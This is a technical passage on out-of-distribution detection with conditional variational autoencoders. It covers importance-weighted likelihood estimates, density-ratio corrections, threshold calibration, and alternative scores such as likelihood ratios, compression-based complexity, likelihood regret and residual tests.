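Scoring an input takes one pass through the classifier and the encoder but 100 passes through the decoder. The "single forward pass" that Che and colleagues list among the DVN's advantages therefore applies only to the classifier and the encoder.

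### Why more codes raise the estimate

The method comes from Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, who used it to train VAEs as well as to evaluate them. It works because the average weight is correct in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[w] = \int q(z|x)\,\frac{q(z)\,p(x|z,\hat y)}{q(z|x)}\,dz = \int q(z)\,p(x|z,\hat y)\,dz.$$

The right-hand side equals $p_d(x|\hat y)$ when the label and the code are independent and the decoder is perfect. Taking the logarithm makes the score too low on average, because the logarithm is concave and the expected log of an average is therefore at most the log of its expectation. With $k=1$, the score's expectation is the ELBO with $q(z)$ in place of the prior.

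Adding codes never increases the bias. The average of $k+1$ weights equals the mean of the $k+1$ averages of $k$ weights formed by leaving out one weight at a time. Because the log is concave, the log of the full average is at least the mean of the logs of these leave-one-out averages. Burda and colleagues use this argument to prove that the expected score never falls as $k$ grows. They also prove that it converges to the log-likelihood if the weights are bounded.

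In the two-code model from the first section, an encoder that picks each code half the time produces weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected score is $-0.916$ with one sampled code, $-0.805$ with two and $-0.695$ with 100, compared with a true value of $-0.693$. *Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2019) points out that some gap remains for any finite $k$ unless the encoder matches the posterior exactly.

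A single run of the estimate rarely overshoots the true log-likelihood by much. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overshooting by $b$ nats or more is at most $e^{-b}$, which is less than 0.7% for 5 nats. No similar limit applies to underestimates.

The number of codes used varies widely. Burda and colleagues evaluated their models with 5,000 per image, while *Memorize Early, Then Query* (2026) trains an outlier detector with two.

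### When the encoder proposes bad codes

Whether 100 codes are enough depends on how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior $p(z|x,\hat y)$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the necessary and sufficient number is about

$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{proposal})\big).$$

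Here the target is the posterior and the proposal is $q(z|x)$. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is the divergence in the opposite direction, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that the number of samples needed is small. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the result for rare events and calls this exponential the critical threshold for the sample size.

Since $\log 100 = 4.6$, a hundred codes are enough for a divergence of about 4.6 nats, which is very little in 128 dimensions. Suppose the posterior and the encoder's Gaussian have the same width but their means differ by 0.44 standard deviations in every coordinate. The divergence is then 12.5 nats, which requires a few hundred thousand codes. With a single code, the score is 12.5 nats too low on average, and with 100 codes it is still about 4 nats too low.

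If the means differ by two standard deviations per coordinate, the divergence is 256 nats. The largest of 100 weights then makes up nearly all of the average, and the score is about 204 nats too low, an error that no feasible number of codes would correct.

Errors of this size occur even on familiar data. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, trained VAEs with fixed-variance Gaussian decoders on handwritten digits. They compared the importance-weighted estimate with annealed importance sampling, a slower method that moves codes towards the posterior in many small steps and collects a weight at each one. Both methods tend to underestimate the log-likelihood, so the higher figure is almost certainly closer to the true value. For a VAE with a 50-dimensional code, the importance-weighted estimate on test digits was 826 nats even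 with 200,000 codes per image, compared with 991 for the annealed method. For a 10-dimensional code, the figures were 486 and 705.

Wu and colleagues also report that the importance-weighted estimate was at least 33 nats too low on training digits and at least 187 on test digits. They suggest that the encoder had overfitted the training images. When they binarized the digits and used a decoder suited to black-and-white pixels, the error was only about 1 nat.

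The difference probably has to do with how sharply the decoder determines the code. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that target and proposal move apart as observation noise shrinks or dimension grows. A small decoder variance is equivalent to low observation noise. In that analysis the proposal is a fixed prior, whereas an encoder can learn to narrow its Gaussian along with the posterior, but only for images like those in the training set.

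For an OOD input, the encoder's codes may be far from the ones that explain the input best, and the score will be too low by an unknown amount. This error happens to help detection, but it means that the score of an OOD input isn't really an estimate of $\log p(x|\hat y)$, and that a better estimate could make a worse detector. In the example with a 256-nat divergence, going from 100 codes to 10,000 raises the score by about 26 nats, while the score of a well-encoded image hardly changes. Anyone who changes $k$ should therefore recompute the threshold and repeat the tests.

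In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) use the encoder's error as an OOD score. They refit the code distribution to each input separately and measure how much the ELBO rises. According to Salehi and colleagues, the rise is small for familiar inputs and large for OOD inputs.

The annealed method can estimate the log-likelihood itself, but it takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues ran 16 chains per image through 10,000 intermediate distributions with ten steps each, or 1.6 million steps. Starting the chains from the encoder's codes gave about the same accuracy with a tenth as many intermediate distributions. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) computes both estimates and keeps the larger, which is sensible when both are lower bounds.

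### Estimating the density of the codes

The weight also needs $q(z)$, for which there is no simple formula. Che and colleagues train a discriminator $D(z)$ to tell samples from the Gaussian prior from encoded training images. $D$ outputs the probability that a code came from the prior. With equal numbers of both, the best possible $D$ is $p(z)/(p(z)+q(z))$, and solving for $q(z)$ gives

$$q(z) = p(z)\,\frac{1-D(z)}{D(z)}.$$

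The two densities are equal where $D = 0.5$, so the score does not change. Where $D = 0.2$, encoded images are four times as common as prior samples. If $D = 0.2$ for every code drawn for an input, the input's log-score rises by $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats.

The correction is sensitive to small changes in $D$ when $D$ is near 0 or 1. An output of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats and an output of 0.000001 adds 13.8, so a difference that hardly affects the discriminator's accuracy moves the score by about 7 nats. In single precision, the sigmoid that produces $D$ rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, which makes the estimate of $q(z)$ zero. An implementation can avoid this rounding by using the sigmoid's input $t$ directly, since $\log q(z) = \log p(z) - t(z)$.

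Even with careful arithmetic, the estimated ratio can be far off, because once a discriminator separates the two sources, getting the ratio right barely lowers its loss. Suppose the training codes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 128 coordinates. At a typical training code, $\log q(z)$ exceeds $\log p(z)$ by 40.7 nats, so $t$ should be about $-41$. But at $t=-10$ the discriminator's loss on that code is only 0.00005 nats, and training may well stop there.

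This error does harm because it varies from code to code, whereas a constant error would shift the threshold by the same amount as the scores. A code with 1.5 times the usual squared length should score 32 nats below a typical one. If $t$ is stuck at $-10$ for both, their scores differ only through the prior, by 8 nats.

If the discriminator consists of ReLU units, $t$ grows at most linearly with a code's distance from the centre, while $\log p(z)$ falls with the square of that distance. Codes very far from both sources therefore still get a low density. The density is unreliable at moderate distances, where an OOD image is likely to land if it shares edges and colours with the training images.

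The exact $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's Gaussians over all 50,000 training images. It can be computed directly, but it has a narrow peak at each training image's code and very little density between the peaks. In 128 dimensions, the code of a new cat photograph could score more than a hundred nats lower than that of a training photograph, just because the new one was not in the training set. A useful estimate has to be smoother, and the discriminator provides some smoothing. In Che and colleagues' ablation, the discriminator performs better than the plain prior.

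### Which part of the score dominates

The log of a weight is a sum of the reconstruction term $\log p(x|z,\hat y)$ and the latent term $\log q(z) - \log q(z|x)$. For a Gaussian decoder with variance $s^2$ and 3,072 pixel values, the reconstruction term is

$$\log p(x|z,\hat y) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{3072}{2s^2}\,\mathrm{MSE},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel value. The variance therefore sets the exchange rate between pixel errors and unusual codes.

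With $s^2 = 0.01$, a plain OOD image with an MSE of 0.002 gains $3072 \times 0.008/0.02$, or about 1,229 nats, over a textured photograph with an MSE of 0.010. Its code might also be twice as far from the centre as usual, which would be extraordinary for a training image. If the training codes follow a standard Gaussian, that distance lowers the image's score by only 192 nats, so the detector still accepts it by a wide margin.

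| Decoder variance $s^2$ | Gain when MSE falls from 0.010 to 0.002 | Loss for a code twice as far out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,229 nats | 192 nats |
| 0.1 | 123 nats | 192 nats |
| 1 | 12 nats | 192 nats |

The same detector can therefore reject or accept the same image depending on a number that many papers don't report. The two effects balance at a variance of about 0.064.

### Choosing the decoder's distribution

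The way the loss is coded often sets the variance unintentionally. In their diagram of the DVN, Che and colleagues label the reconstruction term only "L2 loss". A squared error summed over the pixels corresponds to a variance of 1 if it is multiplied by one half, and 0.5 if it isn't. If the code averages over the 3,072 pixel values without the factor of one half, as standard library functions do by default, the implied variance is 1,536 and the reconstruction term becomes very small compared with the KL term.

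Maximum likelihood sets the variance $s^2$ to the mean squared error on the training data. An error of 0.010 gives a variance of 0.01, the setting at which plain images gain most. A variance of 1 gives the latent term a noticeable effect on the score, but it assumes noise wider than the whole brightness scale, so the score is no longer a realistic log-density for photographs. I know of no principle that resolves this conflict.

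The variance used in training still matters if the variance is changed only for scoring, because the posterior over codes depends on it. An encoder trained with one variance therefore gives a worse proposal distribution when scoring uses another.

A decoder can also learn a separate variance for each pixel. Wu and colleagues report at least 2,200 nats on handwritten digits with such a decoder, compared with 991 for their best fixed-variance VAE. Part of the gain can come from assigning a very small variance to pixels near the border, which are always close to black. This can help or hurt a detector. If the decoder has learned a standard deviation of 0.01 for a border pixel, an error of 0.1 there lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats, but any OOD image with a black border gets the full increase in likelihood from those pixels. A lower limit on the variance keeps a few such pixels from dominating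 the score.

Decoders for discrete pixels can also be biased. A Bernoulli decoder outputs the probability that a pixel is white, but many implementations apply it to grey values as well. Its score then depends on brightness even when the reconstruction is perfect. A mid-grey value lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 2$, while a black or white value doesn't lower it at all, so an image of 3,072 mid-grey values scores 2,129 nats lower than a purely black-and-white one. The categorical decoder of the 2018 VAEs has no such bias and cannot produce unbounded densities, but those VAEs still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images from the training distribution.

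### Which label to score

A detector with a fixed list of labels could avoid relying on the predicted label by taking the highest score over all the labels, or by averaging the densities, weighted by label frequency. The logarithm of that average is $\log p(x)$.

| Score | OOD inputs | Wrong labels | Decoder runs for 10 classes and $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label, $\log p(x\vert\hat y)$ | Yes, if they score low under $\hat y$ | Yes | 100 |
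| Best label, $\max_y \log p(x\vert y)$ | Yes, if they score low under every label | No | 1,000 |
| Average, $\log\sum_y p(y)\,p(x\vert y)$ | Yes, if they score low under every label | No | 1,000 |

The best-label and average scores give nearly the same detector. With ten equally common classes, the average score is never above the best-label score and at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, below it. The altered cat that the classifier labels a truck still scores well as a cat, and neither score depends on $\hat y$, so both detectors accept it.

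Trying every label instead of only the predicted one can help if the only aim is to find OOD inputs, since an in-distribution image isn't flagged as OOD just because the classifier mislabeled it. But with ten classes, an OOD input also has ten chances to match a label instead of one. Only the decoder needs extra computation, because the encoder doesn't take the label as input and the codes and their densities are the same for every class. With 100 classes, the decoder runs 10,000 times per input, and if the labels are captions, there is no fixed list to try.

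### Setting the threshold on familiar data

Che and colleagues set $\delta$ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution validation images. Several earlier detectors also needed OOD examples, and their settings were tuned on 1,000 images from each pair of datasets. Setting the threshold without OOD examples is an advantage because someone deploying a detector seldom has a sample of the OOD inputs it will receive. However, one cannot tell from in-distribution validation images which decoder variance or penalty weight $\lambda$ would reject the most OOD inputs.

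The validation images must not come from the training set. With the annealed method, Wu and colleagues measured 1,299 nats on training digits but only 991 on test digits for their larger VAE, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the training digits could reject most new ones.

The validation images should also carry the classifier's predicted labels, as test inputs do. The classifier that Che and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, mislabels 22.27% of the test images. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution images rejects only 5%, so even if every rejected image is mislabelled, it still accepts more than three quarters of the classifier's mistakes. If wrong labels lower the score, the threshold ends up among the scores of mislabelled images, where many OOD inputs may lie too. Setting the threshold on correctly labelled validation images avoids this,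 but the detector then rejects more than 5% of in-distribution inputs.

### Conformal calibration and per-class thresholds

Conformal calibration turns the 95% target into a guarantee for finite samples. Score $n$ validation images, and for a new input with score $s$ compute

$$\pi = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector rejects the input if $\pi \le 0.05$. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the validation images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%. With 1,000 validation images, this is equivalent to setting $\delta$ to the 50th lowest validation score. With fewer than 19 validation images, the detector can never reject an input.

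The guarantee is an average over possible validation sets. For a given set of 1,000 images, the true rejection rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and for a set of 100, by about 2 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, which would reject 5% of both ordinary and OOD inputs. It no longer holds when the ordinary inputs change, for instance after the camera is replaced.

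A single threshold can reject very different fractions of each class. Suppose smooth aeroplane pictures score 300 nats higher on average than textured frog pictures, with a standard deviation of 100 nats in each class, and the classes are equally common. The threshold that rejects 5% overall rejects 10% of the frogs and almost no aeroplanes. An OOD input classified as an aeroplane can score 400 nats below the average aeroplane and still pass.

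Setting a separate threshold for each predicted label corrects this by rejecting 5% of the images in each group. In the example, the threshold for aeroplanes rises by 264 nats and the one for frogs falls by 36, so the detector becomes much stricter with OOD inputs labelled "aeroplane" and slightly more lenient with those labelled "frog". However, each threshold is based on fewer validation images. Ten thousand images spread over 100 classes leave about 100 per class, which makes each class's rejection rate uncertain by about 2 points.

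### What a rejection means when OOD inputs are rare

False alarms outnumber correct rejections even when OOD inputs are ten times as common as in the first section's example. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector has the TNR of 98.4% at 95% TPR that Che and colleagues report for house numbers against CIFAR-10. It correctly rejects about 98 of the 100 OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about one rejection in six is correct.

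Even a better detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise the share of flagged inputs that are OOD only from 16.6% to 16.8%, because almost all the false alarms come from setting the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. Accepting 99% would cut false alarms from 495 to 99, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs. If a missed OOD input does as much damage as 20 false alarms, accepting 99% is worthwhile as long as the detector misses fewer than 20 additional OOD inputs.

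The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to rejected inputs. Che and colleagues suggest passing them to a second classifier that is more robust to adversarial examples but less accurate on ordinary images. This takes much less work than asking a person to look at each one.

Some of the 495 apparent false alarms may be correct warnings that the classifier chose the wrong label. Che and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of 4.51%, so it would mislabel about 446 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs. A detector that scores the predicted label is supposed to reject those inputs. In the best case, it would reject all of them, and they would make up about nine in ten of the apparent false alarms.

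## Scores that correct the likelihood

A smooth, unfamiliar image can score higher than a textured, familiar one because a log-likelihood partly reflects how hard an image is to describe under any model. Several corrections subtract an estimate of that difficulty. For a conditional VAE, they have the form

$$s(x) = \log p(x|\hat y) - \log r(x),$$

where $r$ is a reference density. The detector accepts $x$ if $s(x)\ge\delta$.

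By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the first term were the true in-distribution density and $r$ were the true density of the OOD inputs, no other score could reject more OOD inputs while accepting the same fraction of in-distribution inputs. For the one-dimensional Gaussians with means 0 and 2, the ratio produces the same left-to-right ranking that outperformed the exact density. In practice nobody knows the OOD density, so every choice of $r$ is a guess about it.

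### A background model as the reference

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the likelihood's failures on the parts of an input that carry no meaning, such as the black area around a garment. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels.

Their reference is a second model with the same architecture, trained on copies of the training images in which each pixel value has a fixed chance, usually 10% to 20%, of being replaced with a random one. This destroys the shapes but keeps the general statistics, so the two models should assign similar likelihoods to the background and different likelihoods to the object. The correction raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

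The likelihood ratio also helped on DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a model on sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes that biologists discovered later. The likelihood mostly followed the share of G and C in a sequence, and its AUROC was 62.6%. The ratio reached 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers.

For a conditional VAE, the reference could be a second VAE trained on damaged images without labels. If it also received $\hat y$, the subtraction could cancel some of the evidence about the label. The second VAE requires an extra training run, a second score per input, and a choice of damage rate. Ren and colleagues tuned the damage rate on OOD data different from the test set, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and report that simulated OOD data also work.

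The ratio can fail even on in-distribution data, and this failure can be detected without OOD data. When Wang and colleagues used PixelCNN++ with its standard settings, the ratio gave held-out CIFAR-10 images much lower scores than training images and so marked them as outliers. They had to switch to a smaller model and train it for only 20 epochs.

In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) use a reference model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The table gives their results in bits per dimension for models trained on CIFAR-10.

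| Test images | Full model | Local model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

The full model assigns SVHN a higher log-likelihood than CIFAR-10, by 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 2,108 nats per image. The gap is even larger under the local model, so the ratio of the full model's likelihood to the local model's favours CIFAR-10 by 277 nats per image. What the full model has learned beyond local texture adds 0.13 bits per dimension to the log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and almost nothing to that of SVHN images. A conditional VAE could use the same local model as its reference, provided that both likelihoods are in the same units.

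### Subtracting the compressed size

A file compressor needs no training and can also serve as the reference. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compress each image without loss and define

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher $S$ means that the image is more likely to be OOD. A code of $b$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-b}$, so $S$ is a log-likelihood ratio between the compressor and the model.

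To test the link between complexity and likelihood, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels. As the images became simpler, their likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose. Across the datasets tested, compressed size and log-likelihood had a correlation of $-0.90$ or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone does about as badly on house numbers as Glow's likelihood, with an AUROC of 7.7% compared with 8.3%.

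With FLIF, a modern image compressor, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% on SVHN, from 62.1% to 86.3% on CelebA and from 60.9% to 93.1% on traffic signs. The 73.6% on CIFAR-100 overstates how well the score separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, because Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the training images, and even held-out CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 61.8% against those.

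The choice of compressor matters more than they suggest in their summary. Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST had an AUROC of 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. But with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the test set, JPEG2000 was the best of the three.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to diffusion models. It finds that complexity strongly affects the parts of a diffusion model's ELBO that come from low noise levels, and it reports results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time.

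### Two images by hand

Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10 scores a photograph of a horse and a picture of a house number, each with 3,072 pixel values. The horse image compresses to 1,536 bytes, or 12,288 bits, which is 4.0 bits per value. The house number image compresses to 960 bytes, or 2.5 bits per value.

| | Model, $-\log_2 p(x)$ | Compressor, $L(x)$ | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (familiar) | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
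| House number (unfamiliar) | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |

Under the raw likelihood, the house number scores higher than the horse by 1.1 bits per value, or 2,342 nats in total. After the correction, the horse scores higher by 0.4 bits per value, or 852 nats. The model needs fewer bits than the compressor for both images, but it saves twice as many on the horse.

Both values of $S$ are negative, so one of the decision rules that Serrà and colleagues suggest, calling an input OOD when $S>0$, would accept both images. A threshold set on familiar validation images avoids this problem.

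For a conditional VAE, we replace $\log_2 p(x)$ with the score under $\hat y$, converted from nats to bits per dimension. If the decoder is Gaussian and pixel values run from 0 to 1, we also add 8 bits per value to the negative log-density, because the compressor assigns probabilities to 256 discrete levels. This constant does not change the ranking.

The decoder's variance affects whether the corrected score rejects noise. Suppose the decoder can only output mid-grey for an image of random pixels, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.083. With a variance of 1, the noise's log-likelihood is only 113 nats below that of a photograph with an error of 0.010. But the noise takes 8 bits per value to compress and the photograph takes 4, so the correction raises the noise's score by 8,517 nats relative to the photograph's, and the detector accepts the noise. With a variance of 0.01, the gap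 in log-likelihood grows to 11,264 nats, which is larger than the correction, so the detector rejects the noise. The correction therefore needs a decoder whose likelihoods are realistic in absolute terms.

### Dividing by the model's own marginal density

A conditional VAE already contains another possible reference, the density $p(x)$ averaged over labels. Using it seems natural, since it needs no second model, but it removes the evidence that an OOD detector needs. Moving $\log p(x)$ to the left-hand side of the Bayes' rule identity for the conditional score gives

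$$\log p(x|y) - \log p(x) = \log p(y|x) - \log p(y).$$

The right-hand side measures how much more probable the label is given the image than without it. The density of $x$ cancels out, so the score does not reflect how familiar the image is.

With ten equally common classes, an ordinary truck that the generative model labels "truck" with probability 0.9 has a ratio of $\log 0.9 + \log 10$, or 2.2 nats. If the model also assigns a scanned invoice to "truck" with probability 0.9, the invoice scores 2.2 nats too, even if its log-density is thousands of nats lower. The altered cat, whose probability of being a truck is one in a million, scores $-11.5$ nats.

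The ratio therefore tests for wrong labels. It can detect an OOD input only if the generative model assigns a higher likelihood to a class other than the classifier's prediction, or similar likelihoods to several classes. An input that is equally likely under all ten classes scores 0, just 2.3 nats below the maximum. If the decoder's output does not depend on the label, every input scores 0.

The ratio takes as much computation as averaging over all the labels. Because every class uses the same codes, part of the estimation error should cancel.

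The identity also shows what a background model or compressor adds to a conditional score:

$$\log p(x|\hat y) - \log r(x) = \big[\log p(x) - \log r(x)\big] + \big[\log p(\hat y|x) - \log p(\hat y)\big].$$

The first bracket is the correction for an unconditional model, and the second is the label test. With a separate reference $r$, the score can use both kinds of evidence. But the first bracket usually varies by hundreds of nats and can easily hide a label disagreement of 14 nats. A detector meant to catch both OOD inputs and wrong labels may do better with a separate threshold for each bracket.

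### Refitting the code to one input

Likelihood regret, the score of Xiao, Yan and Amit, compares the VAE with itself. Let $\mathcal L(x;q)$ be the ELBO when $q$ is the distribution of codes for $x$. The regret is

$$R(x) = \max_{q}\,\mathcal L(x;q) - \mathcal L\big(x;q(z|x)\big),$$

where the maximum is over Gaussian distributions and the decoder stays fixed. A high regret suggests an OOD input. Since the ELBO equals $\log p(x)$ minus a divergence, and $\log p(x)$ is the same in both terms,

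$$R(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q^*\,\|\,p(z|x)\big),$$

where $q^*$ is the refitted distribution. The likelihood cancels, along with its bias towards simple images. What remains is the encoder's avoidable error on this input, which training reduces only for familiar data.

In a conditional VAE, the refit would use the decoder's output under $\hat y$. In the earlier example of one-number cats and trucks, suppose the decoder adds the code to the class average, and both the prior and the decoder have variance 1. For a cat at $-3$, the encoder outputs a code centred on 0. If the label is "truck", this code leaves an error of 6 and lowers the ELBO by 18 nats. Refitting moves the code to $-3$ and halves that drop to 9 nats, so the regret is 9 nats. Under the correct label, the regret is zero. An encoder that does not receive the label cannot adjust its code when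 the label is wrong, so regret should also increase for wrong labels.

The method needs no second model, but it needs an optimisation for each input. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, 100 gradient steps take about as much as 300 forward passes through the decoder.

Regret depends on the encoder's errors, which may be few. Xing, Feng and colleagues (*Learning by Erasing*, 2024) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 using Xiao and colleagues' experimental setup. It reconstructed house numbers well, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, or a mean squared error of about 0.004. With a decoder variance of 0.01, even a perfect reconstruction would raise the log-likelihood by only about 610 nats, which still leaves room for a useful signal. The result counts against Che and colleagues' assumption that a VAE reconstructs OOD images badly, though a VAE trained on house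 numbers reconstructed CIFAR-10 images far worse, at 10 decibels.

The regret may be small for an image of random noise, even though the image is plainly OOD. If no code lets the decoder reproduce the image, refitting cannot gain much.

### Comparing the levels of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, $z_1$ to $z_L$, and generates each layer from the one above. Cui, Wu and Han (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior*, trained one with six layers on handwritten digits. Resampling the top layers changed the digit's main features, while resampling the lower layers had much less effect.

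Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, build a score on this division of labour. They compute the ordinary ELBO, $\mathcal L$, and a second bound, $\mathcal L^{>k}$, in which the encoder supplies only the codes above layer $k$ and the model generates the rest from them:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal L(x) - \mathcal L^{>k}(x).$$

The difference is large when the model needs the encoder's low-level codes to explain the image. Suppose a familiar photograph scores $-6{,}800$ nats with all its codes and $-7{,}100$ with only the top-level ones, while a house number scores $-4{,}500$ and $-5{,}200$. The house number has the higher likelihood on both bounds, but the detector flags it because its score drops by 700 nats, compared with 300 for the photograph.

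The score requires only an extra set of decoder runs, but the model must have at least two latent layers. A DVN has only one. Treating the label as the top layer would not work, because a label such as "cat" does not specify pose or background, so the likelihood of every photograph would fall a great deal. A hierarchical DVN would need the label-independence penalty on all its codes together, since two layers can jointly reveal a class even if neither does alone.

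### Two-sided tests

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues keeps the likelihood but rejects values that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \Big|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat H\Big|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training set. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of size $M$ from held-out familiar images and take the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$. Estimating $\hat H$ from the model's own samples works much worse. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, that version flagged none of the NotMNIST batches of 25, while the standard one flagged all of them.

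The test's detection rate depends heavily on batch size. If familiar scores follow a Gaussian and OOD scores are shifted by one standard deviation, a two-sided test that rejects 1% of familiar inputs catches 6% of single OOD inputs, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. The rate rose similarly with a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, where the test flagged 37% of MNIST pairs and 94% of batches of ten.

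Averaging over a batch helps only when unfamiliar inputs arrive together. A single invoice among 24 ordinary photographs shifts the average by only one twenty-fifth of its own deviation. A classifier that has to answer immediately also cannot wait for 24 more inputs.

Applied to single images ($M=1$), the two-sided test improves detection for some dataset pairs and worsens it for others. When Serrà and colleagues used it with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 8.3% to 84.5% on SVHN but fell from 62.1% to 45.8% on CelebA. Larger batches do not always help. For a model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues report an AUROC of 5.7% for batches of five and 0.9% for batches of ten. Nalisnick and colleagues found with Glow that the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new faces was. This probably explains the drop,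 because averaging over more images would then make the test more consistently wrong.

Adding the test to a conditional VAE takes little work. Smooth classes score higher than textured ones, so we compute the mean validation score separately for each predicted label. We then reject an input whose score is too far above or below the mean for its predicted label.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

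Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but why?*, train several models and penalize inputs on which they disagree. Their score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the mean and variance run over the models. It targets errors that differ from one training run to the next. They reported AUROCs of 100% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 76.6% for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

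Other groups got different results. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models and found that SVHN's scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or were higher, and neither changing the optimiser nor stopping early made a difference. Ren and colleagues measured 22.1% for FashionMNIST against MNIST with five PixelCNN++ models, and Wang and colleagues measured 14% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with VAEs.

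In the 2018 experiments, SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeded that of CIFAR-10 by 2,289 nats. To offset this gap, the variance between models has to be 2,289 higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, which requires a standard deviation of at least about 48 nats on SVHN. The correction also depends on the unit. In bits per dimension, a standard deviation of 48 nats becomes 0.022 and the variance is 0.0005, while the gap in the mean is still 1.075. Normalising the likelihood first, as is common, therefore makes the correction negligible.

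An ensemble of five DVNs needs five encoders, five decoders and five adversaries, and takes 500 decoder runs per input. The score has failed to replicate too often to justify that much computation.

### Structure left in the residual

The test of Wang and colleagues does not use the likelihood at all. It examines what is left after the model has explained as much of the image as it can. For a familiar image, the remainder should be noise. For an unfamiliar one, it tends to keep visible structure, such as the outline of a face. The VAE version works as follows:

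1. Subtract the VAE's reconstruction from the image.
2. Remove the linear correlations that such residuals usually have on training images.
3. Read the result as a sequence of $d$ numbers and compute its autocorrelation $\hat\rho_l$ at each lag $l$, that is, the correlation between values $l$ places apart.
4. Add the squares to get $Q = d\sum_l\hat\rho_l^2$, and reject the input if $Q$ is too large.

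In a colour image 32 pixels wide, each row takes up 96 places in the sequence. Wang and colleagues therefore use only lags that are multiples of 96, up to 1,200, which gives 12 lags. For pure noise, $Q$ is about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. A single correlation of 0.1 adds 31 to $Q$, so even faint structure is easy to detect.

With a 512-dimensional VAE trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 19% to 94%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 4% to 88%. To see whether the test detects more than texture, Wang and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, leaving out vehicles and all animals except insects. The remaining photographs come from the same collection as CIFAR-10 but show different subjects. The AUROC was 80%, compared with 58% for the raw likelihood.

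A version without any neural network, using only the linear correlations between the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, still reached 95% on SVHN. The researchers conclude that the standard benchmarks mostly reward sensitivity to low-level differences. This version reached only 60% on the CIFAR-100 classes, so the VAE does contribute something there.

In a DVN, the reconstruction would use $\hat y$, and if the decoder draws truck parts over a cat, the residuals should be structured. The test needs one reconstruction per input and one covariance matrix, estimated from the training residuals. It uses only the decoder's output image, so the assumed decoder variance is not part of the score.

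### Predicting an erased patch

A VAE that receives a complete image can learn to copy parts of it. Xing and colleagues prevent this by erasing the central 16 × 16 pixels of a 32 × 32 image and having a network predict them from their surroundings. The score is

$$e(x) = -\frac1N\log_2 p(x_{\text{patch}}\,|\,x_{\text{rest}}),$$

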